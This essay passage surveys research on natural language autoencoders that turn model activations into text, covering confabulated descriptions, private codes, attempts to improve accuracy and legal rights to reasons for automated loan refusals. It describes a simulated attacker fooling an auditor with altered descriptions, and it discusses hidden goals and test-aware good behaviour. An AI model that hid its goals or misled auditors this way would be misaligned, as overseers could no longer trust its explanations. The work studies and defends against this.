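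The experiment also covers only one autoencoder, and all the false descriptions it tests concern the content of the conversation. Someone who read the conversation might get nearly every comparison right, but Denamganaï hasn't run that control. The rebuilt activation might also contain the information in a form that the cosine doesn't measure. A small trained classifier was much better than the cosine at spotting superficially altered descriptions (90% against 53%), but Denamganaï hasn't yet tried it on the false descriptions.

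### Descriptions that are almost entirely false

The strongest evidence for the premise that words can identify an activation while misdescribing it comes from *How robust are natural language autoencoders to initialization?* (Zhang and Turner, 2026). Zhang and Turner warm-started an autoencoder on entirely implausible statements instead of Claude's summaries. After the main training, it could rebuild activations nearly as well as a normal autoencoder, although 99.3% of its statements were still implausible.

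Denamganaï reports that the autoencoder explained 0.68 of the variance with the implausible start and 0.70 with the normal one. The main training also cut the normal autoencoder's share of plausible statements from 21% to 7.6%. A language model of uncertain reliability judged plausibility, but the autoencoder with the implausible start would be a clear counterexample even if the language model misjudged many statements.

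For this to work, the reconstructor must have learned what the false statements indicate. Dingeto saw such private codes develop in small artificial stories and marketplace scenes. Each text came from a template with slots for facts, so Dingeto knew which statements were true. In all five runs of standard training, the reconstructor came to rely on false statements about some slots. One code used a slot that the target model hadn't read yet, so the statement couldn't have described anything in the activation.

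Dingeto confirmed that these were private codes by scoring the same descriptions with a reconstructor that had never seen the pair's output. The share of coded claims that affected reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims kept their effect. The earlier tests with paraphrases and translations couldn't rule out this kind of content-based code. It is unclear how common such codes are in large autoencoders, where most false claims may have no effect on reconstruction.

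### Changing the training

Lek and colleagues tried to fix the reward, which can give no credit for a correct description. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point right (1, 0), left (−1, 0), up (0, 1) or down (0, −1), and is correctly described as horizontal. The description rules out half the possibilities but doesn't lower the reconstructor's average error. If the reconstructor guesses "right", its squared error is 0 half the time and 4 the other half, an average of 2. Without the description, the same guess gives errors of 0, 4, 2 and 2, which also average 2.

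Flow-NLA gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation as well as the description, and scores how well it removes the noise. If the noisy copy lies about halfway between right and up, knowing that the original was horizontal is enough to infer that it pointed right. The score therefore rewards information in the description that the ordinary test ignores. The table gives the share of claims that the text contradicted or didn't support.

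| Target model | Released autoencoder | Retrained with the ordinary reward | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | None tested | 81.3% | 72.8% |

The descriptions stayed about as useful for predicting the text and the model's behaviour. This is an improvement, but most claims still lacked support. Lek and colleagues note that the richer reward doesn't require a description to be true.

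In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) used a language model to compare each description with the text, rewarding true claims and penalising false ones. Doing this for a short period at the end of training made checkable claims substantially more accurate. When they did it throughout training, the descriptions became vague, presumably because a vague claim is harder to get wrong. For one text, a normal description began "DIY indie music blog in Washington DC", while the vague version was "Music listing involving release or artist context".

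The judge neither rewarded nor penalised claims about the model's inner state, because it had no way to check them. The method therefore does not directly encourage accuracy in the claims that a justification needs. It could also mislead a reader who checks a few facts about the text, finds them right, and assumes that the claims about the model's reasons are equally reliable.

Bazzani and Mossing also gave the verbalizer activations from 28 layers instead of one, and a summary of activations from earlier tokens. Together with the reward for accuracy, these changes improved results on most of their tests. Another version uses activations averaged over many tokens, so long conversations take less computation to cover. Averaging helped to reveal invented information that spanned many tokens, but hid a secret word that was prominent at only one.

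Scores on all of Bazzani and Mossing's tests rose during the first 100 of 500 training steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became less likely to mention a plausible method for a mathematics problem or to reveal when a book was written. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that details more useful for rebuilding the activation replaced details useful to an auditor.

### Training the model to be readable

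Dingeto took a different approach and changed the target model. While the model trains, small extra predictors read its activations and try to recover chosen facts, such as which of 64 words appeared in the recent text. The training minimises

total loss = language loss + w × prediction loss

where w sets how much the predictors matter. The model therefore learns to keep the chosen facts in a form that a simple probe can read. Dingeto calls this method RECAP, and checks it with new probes that weren't involved in the training.

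RECAP had little effect on the ordinary language performance of Pythia-160M, a small language model. A new verbalizer's statements about which words had appeared were true 44% of the time, compared with 6% for a model trained without RECAP. A probe was more reliable. Given one true and one false statement from the verbalizer, it picked out the true one about 96% of the time, compared with 82% without RECAP.

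Dingeto then simulated an attacker trying to deceive an auditor by replacing a true word in a description with the false one that kept the reconstruction score as high as possible. This removed about 87% of the penalty for lying. The probe still distinguished false words from true ones 95% of the time on the RECAP model, but only 51% of the time on the other model.

These results are a good reason to check descriptions against probes instead of reconstruction scores. But RECAP covers only facts that someone chose in advance, it requires training the model in this way, and the facts become harder to read within a few hundred steps if later training omits the predictors. It also doesn't affect whether the model uses the facts. When Dingeto altered the activations that held them, the model's behaviour barely changed.

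### Corroboration by other methods

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't treat reconstruction as proof that a description is true. They recommend treating descriptions as hypotheses and testing them by other means, as they did in their case studies. Šekrst and Geld think this advice works best in the cases where it is least needed, such as explanations of ordinary behaviour, which researchers can often check. Nobody has a record of whether a commercial model has a hidden goal or believes that it is being tested.

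They propose three conditions for using a description as an explanation:

- **Independence:** researchers test a sample of the claims about a state's role by changing the state and observing the model.
- **Reference:** claims that identify a state and claims about its role appear in separate fields, so that readers know which ones the score supports.
- **Stakes:** the evidence has to be stronger when a mistake would cost more. In an audit, a claim about a state's role should pass an intervention before anyone puts it on record.

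Šekrst and Geld suggest an easy way to do the intervention. Researchers edit the claim about the role, then add the resulting change in the rebuilt activation to the model's own activation, as in the rhyme test. If the edit doesn't change the rebuilt activation, the score didn't support the claim. If it does, researchers can check whether the model behaves as the edited claim predicts.

For the "sorry" state, they might change "soften bad news" to "deliver bad news bluntly". A blunter reply would be weak evidence for the original claim, because the edit might act like an instruction, as in the reward experiment. Suppressing the state without adding anything about bluntness would be a better test.

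Such tests also make the problem of hidden goals a little less hopeless than Šekrst and Geld suggest. If a description attributes a model's good behaviour to its awareness of being tested, researchers can suppress the state it describes and see whether the behaviour gets worse, even if they can't tell whether that state is really a belief.

### The missing answer key

These difficulties stem from a problem that Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described in 2021 as eliciting latent knowledge. The problem is how to get a model to truthfully report information it may have that people can't check from outside. Training on questions with known answers doesn't guarantee success, because a decoder could learn to report either what the model knows or what a person reading the same text would conclude. The two give the same answers wherever people can check, so both would do equally well in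 training.

Denamganaï separates three kinds of claim that a description might make. In the case of the rigged calculator, they would be:

| Claim | What would settle it |
|---|---|
| The tool returned 492. | The conversation |
| The model has an answer of 491 stored at this point. | The activation |
| The model relied on its own answer instead of the tool's. | The whole computation that produced the reply |

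Only claims about the conversation can be checked against known answers. The experiments on deleted claims, unsupported claims and rival descriptions all used claims of this kind, and performance on claims about the model's processing could be better or worse.

It would be risky to assume that claims that can't be checked have the same error rate as claims that can. A confabulated name usually conflicts with something in the text, but a confabulated motive may not conflict with anything observable. Šekrst and Geld propose treating the error rate for checkable claims as a minimum for the others. This is a sensible precaution, but the minimum isn't guaranteed, because a decoder could in principle be more accurate about what a model is doing than about names.

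Researchers could get around this problem by causing the internal state deliberately, so that they know what a correct description should say. They could add a direction for some trait to a model's activations without changing the conversation, so that anyone who read only the conversation would have to guess the trait. They could also train a model to have a hidden goal, as in the auditing game with the chocolate recipes. Denamganaï points out that researchers would still need another method to confirm that they had produced the state they intended.

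Bazzani and Mossing built tests with different kinds of answer keys. In one, Qwen3-8B read texts whose authors' ages, native languages or historical periods were known. For almost every wording of the question, the model guessed these facts more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the texts themselves. This suggests that the descriptions can reveal information that a model has but doesn't report, though this test covered only facts about the authors.

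Another test comes much closer to checking whether a description gives the reason for a model's answer. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked, followed by one with a wrong option marked. When the model chose the marked option, they removed the mark and asked again. They concluded that the mark had misled the model if it now answered correctly, and that the mark hadn't been needed if it gave the same wrong answer. This gave them 438 cases of each kind. A judge then had to tell the two kinds apart using a description of the activation at the mark on the wrong option.

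Scores on this test didn't improve after the first 100 training steps, and none of the changes to the autoencoder clearly helped. Bazzani and Mossing also cite a study by Karvonen and colleagues, in which several methods of reading activations, including natural language autoencoders, were no better than the conversation alone for predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's answer. They suggest that an activation may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise. If so, researchers couldn't determine from that activation alone whether the mark was the reason for the answer, even with a better decoder, and would have to remove the mark to find out.

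## Reasons owed to people affected by a decision

People who are refused a bank loan usually want to know what counted against them, whether the bank had its facts right, and what they could change. A complete process explanation would answer these questions badly if it ran to hundreds of pages. So would a sound argument for refusing the loan if the bank's program had refused it for some other reason. European and American law both give people a right to reasons, and both require something between a complete process explanation and an argument that only supports the decision.

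### What European law requires

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet sent CK a score and told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. But the information she received suggested that her credit was very good, so it didn't explain the refusal.

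In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a computer alone makes a decision that significantly affects them. The Court held that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data, so that they can contest the decision.

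An expert appointed in Vienna had wanted Dun & Bradstreet to disclose its formula, CK's value for each factor, and a year of scores from the same calculation so that CK could check her own score. The Court of Justice ruled that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. A company must still give an explanation even if its system is complicated. The Court suggested that telling CK how far different personal data would have changed the result could be enough. A company that claims a trade secret has to show the information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the person may see.

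*EU AI Act Article 86*, agentliability-eu's guide for companies, points out that Article 86 of the Act also covers decisions that a person makes with the help of an AI system. The article applies to most kinds of system that the Act lists as high-risk, including those that rate people's creditworthiness. People harmed by such a decision can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision, unless other EU law already gives them this right.

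The law doesn't make clear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. Read literally, Article 86 has applied since August 2, 2026, the Act's general starting date, because it has no separate date. But the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules for these high-risk systems to December 2, 2027. The postponed rules include Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, though not Article 86 itself. A lender could therefore argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until that date. The regulation also largely exempts systems that are on the market before the postponed rules start, unless their design later changes significantly.

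### What American law requires

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give "the specific reasons" for refusing credit. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the principal reasons and doesn't let lenders say only that an applicant failed to reach a qualifying score (quoted in America's Credit Unions, *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*).

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for these rules, gives its official interpretation in *Comment for 1002.9*. The lender's reasons must accurately describe the factors it actually considered or scored, and must include every principal one. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted. A reason such as "length of residence" or "age of automobile" is enough, even if the applicant can't see what a car's age has to do with repaying a loan.

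ABA Banking Journal's *Compliance question of the month* (2026) discusses a mortgage applicant with a strong credit score and enough income. The bank refused the loan because it couldn't determine whether the income would continue. The journal advises the bank not to give "insufficient income" as the reason, because that would be inaccurate.

In 2022, the CFPB told lenders not to use complex algorithms if this left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons, as ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders* (2022) reported. The agency withdrew that guidance in May 2025, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review*. The duty to give reasons survived because it comes from the Act and Regulation B. A 2026 rule amended other parts of Regulation B, such as those on indirect discrimination, according to the GAO summary *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*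 (2026). A lender who can't find out why its model refused someone therefore still can't lawfully fill in the notice.

States can add their own duties. National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* describes a Colorado law that lets people request human review of an automated decision where commercially reasonable. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, though a federal court order currently restricts its enforcement.

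### A refused loan

Suppose a bank has a language model read online loan applications and approve or refuse them. Marta earns €2,400 a month, pays €900 a month towards existing debts and has lived at her address for 5 months. The model refuses her. Suppose also that its decisions happen to match a simple formula, with 70 points needed for approval:

points = 70 − 0.2 × d + 0.5 × m

Here d is debt payments as a percentage of income, and m is months at the current address, up to 24. Marta's debt payments are 37.5% of her income, so she gets 70 − 7.5 + 2.5 = 65 points. A real model would be far more complicated and the bank wouldn't know its formula, but knowing the formula here lets us check each account of the refusal.

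One method in the CFPB's interpretation for identifying the principal reasons is to compare the applicant with people who only just passed. If those people average −6 points for debt and 7 for residence, Marta is 1.5 points below them on debt and 4.5 below on residence, so her main problem is how recently she moved.

The table shows what four methods from the earlier sections might give her. The last two columns are analysis, since no court has ruled on these methods.

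| Account | What Marta might receive | Enough for a US notice? | Enough under the GDPR? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule trace | Rule 12: if debt payments exceed 35% of income, refuse. | Yes, if a program ran this rule | Probably, if it is short |
| Ontology-based justification | Your debt payments exceed 35% of your income. Anyone above 35% is overcommitted. The bank refuses overcommitted applicants. | No | No |
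| Attribution graph | A diagram of 200 features, with a path from "5 months" through "recently moved" to "refuse" | After someone condenses and tests it | Not as a diagram |
| Decoder's description | The applicant has just moved, has stretched finances and missed a card payment, so the answer is leaning towards refusal. | Not without tests | Not without tests |

Marta could get a real rule trace only if the bank had used a rule-based program, because the model it used ran no such rules. The trace wouldn't explain why the limit is 35%, but American lenders don't have to explain that. If the bank instead fitted rules to the model afterwards, those rules would face Rudin's objection that a surrogate may use different information from the original model.

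The ontology-based justification would mislead Marta, even though it is true and entails the refusal, and a probe might well detect in the activations that she is above the limit. If she cut her debt payments to €800 a month, she would be below the 35% limit, but the model would give her about 65.8 points and refuse her again. The bank would also have left out a principal reason for the refusal.

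The attribution graph contains the right reason, but it closely resembles the description of every step that the Court of Justice found insufficient. An analyst could condense it to "length of residence" and confirm this by intervening on the model. However, the method fails on most prompts, and American lenders have only 30 days to notify an applicant, so a bank couldn't rely on a usable graph for every refusal.

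The decoder's description is easy to read and mentions the recent move, but it also mentions a missed payment that isn't in Marta's file. If the bank copied the description into a notice, it would give her a false reason, and a good reconstruction score wouldn't reveal the error. The bank could still use the description as a list of things to test.

The easiest test is to change one item in the application and run the model again, which requires none of the four methods. With 15 months at her address, Marta would have had exactly 70 points. The Court of Justice suggested that a statement like "You would have got the loan after 15 months at your address" could be sufficient. Marta would also have passed with debt payments of €300 a month, or with 10 months at her address and payments of €600. The bank has to choose which of these to tell her, and waiting may be much easier for her than paying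 off debts.

These statements would be equally true of any model that gave the same answers, whatever steps it used. On this reading, the GDPR can require less than a process explanation. That would be a problem if, for example, the model inferred from her short residence that Marta was an immigrant and refused her for that reason. Detecting this would take a probe for the inference and an intervention to test whether it affected the decision. The Court of Justice says that access to personal data should let people check that the processing is lawful, but the ruling doesn't make clear whether Marta could demand this kind of evidence.

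If a loan officer made the final decision after seeing the model's recommendation, Article 86 would matter more, assuming it applies. None of the four accounts would satisfy it alone, because Marta could also ask about the model's role in the procedure, such as whether the officer is free to overrule it, and the model's activations don't contain that information.

### Whether machines face a double standard

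If a loan officer refused Marta a loan, people would expect reasons in terms of the officer's beliefs and aims, such as a belief that people who have just moved are more likely to default and a desire to avoid losses. They wouldn't ask for a scan of the officer's brain. John Zerilli and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that demanding the internals of a machine is therefore a double standard. They review evidence that human decisions are often opaque too, and conclude that explanations of automated decisions should take the same form as the reasons people give one another.

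The law partly supports Zerilli and colleagues. The Court of Justice doesn't require companies to disclose their full algorithm, and the CFPB's interpretation treats people and scoring systems alike. When a person decides, the reasons must relate to the factors that person actually reviewed. But for both, the reasons must reflect how the decision was actually made, so a plausible set of beliefs and aims isn't enough. Zerilli and colleagues therefore have a good case against giving Marta a printout of activations, but a weaker one against a regulator examining activations to find out whether the bank's stated reason is the real one.

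Defenders of a stricter standard for machines can argue that people can be held to the reasons they give. Marta can ask the officer why a neighbour who moved in the same week got a loan, and the officer then has to find a relevant difference or admit a mistake. A manager can also require the officer to apply the stated reason in later cases. A generated explanation doesn't bind the model like this. Another run might produce a different reason for the same refusal, and follow-up questions might only produce more text of the same kind. Jocelyn Maclure similarly argues in *AI, Explainability and Public Reason* (2021) that comparing a neural network with a single human mind overlooks the institutions that require people to justify their decisions to others.

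However, questioning people is a poor way to find out what caused their decisions. In the experiment with swapped photographs, people gave reasons for choices they hadn't made. A loan officer could likewise defend "length of residence" sincerely and consistently when the real reason was Marta's accent. The causes of a model's decision are easier to test, because the bank can run the model on her application a thousand times with one fact changed, which nobody can do with an officer.

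But Marta can't run the bank's model, just as CK couldn't check Dun & Bradstreet's calculation. Much of the case for a double standard rests on this lack of access, and it would weaken if an independent examiner could rerun decisions on an applicant's behalf. The difference in scale would remain, because a model can apply a bad reason to everyone who applies, not just to the people one officer deals with.

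### Trusting a record instead of an explanation

Alex John London argued in 2019 that accuracy can matter more than explanation in medicine, using the example that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. In *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* (2021), Juan Manuel Durán and Karin Jongsma similarly argue that doctors can be justified in believing the results of an opaque system if it is reliable, meaning it gives correct results most of the time. Evidence of reliability can come from tests of the system, checks that its results are robust, its history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge.

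They also think transparency only shifts the need for trust, since people then need a reason to trust whatever produces the explanation. The invented details in decoders' descriptions support them on this. They don't claim that reliability settles what a doctor should do, because a correct result can still be a bad basis for treating a particular patient.

One critic, Thomas Grote, replied in *Trustworthy Medical AI Systems Need to Know When They Don't Know* (2021). As the title suggests, he thinks a system should indicate when it is uncertain about the case at hand. Average accuracy can hide this uncertainty. Suppose a loan model is right about 97% of 900 long-settled applicants and 77% of 100 who moved recently. It is right 95% of the time overall, but wrong about nearly a quarter of the applicants who, like Marta, moved recently.

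Lenders would also struggle to measure those figures. A bank learns whether the people it lent to repaid, but it rarely learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so its evidence of reliability is weakest for the people who have a right to reasons. Hospitals have less of this problem when they can follow up all their patients, whatever the program predicted.

A model's good track record also gives Marta nothing to dispute. Suppose she had lived at her address for 50 months and someone had typed 5. The correct figure would have given her 74.5 points and the loan. If the bank gave "length of residence" as a reason, she might find the mistake, but a statement that the model is right 95% of the time wouldn't help her find it. American law doesn't allow lenders to offer such a statement instead of specific reasons. The statement also wouldn't explain how the bank had used her data,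 as the GDPR requires.

Reliability may be more useful as a standard for the explanations themselves. A bank could take a sample of refusals, change the factor each explanation gives as the main reason, and count how often the model's decision changes. If a method did well on hundreds of these tests, the bank would have some grounds for trusting it on untested refusals. The bank would need to check the results for each group separately, because a method could do well on average and still regularly give the wrong reason to people who had just moved.
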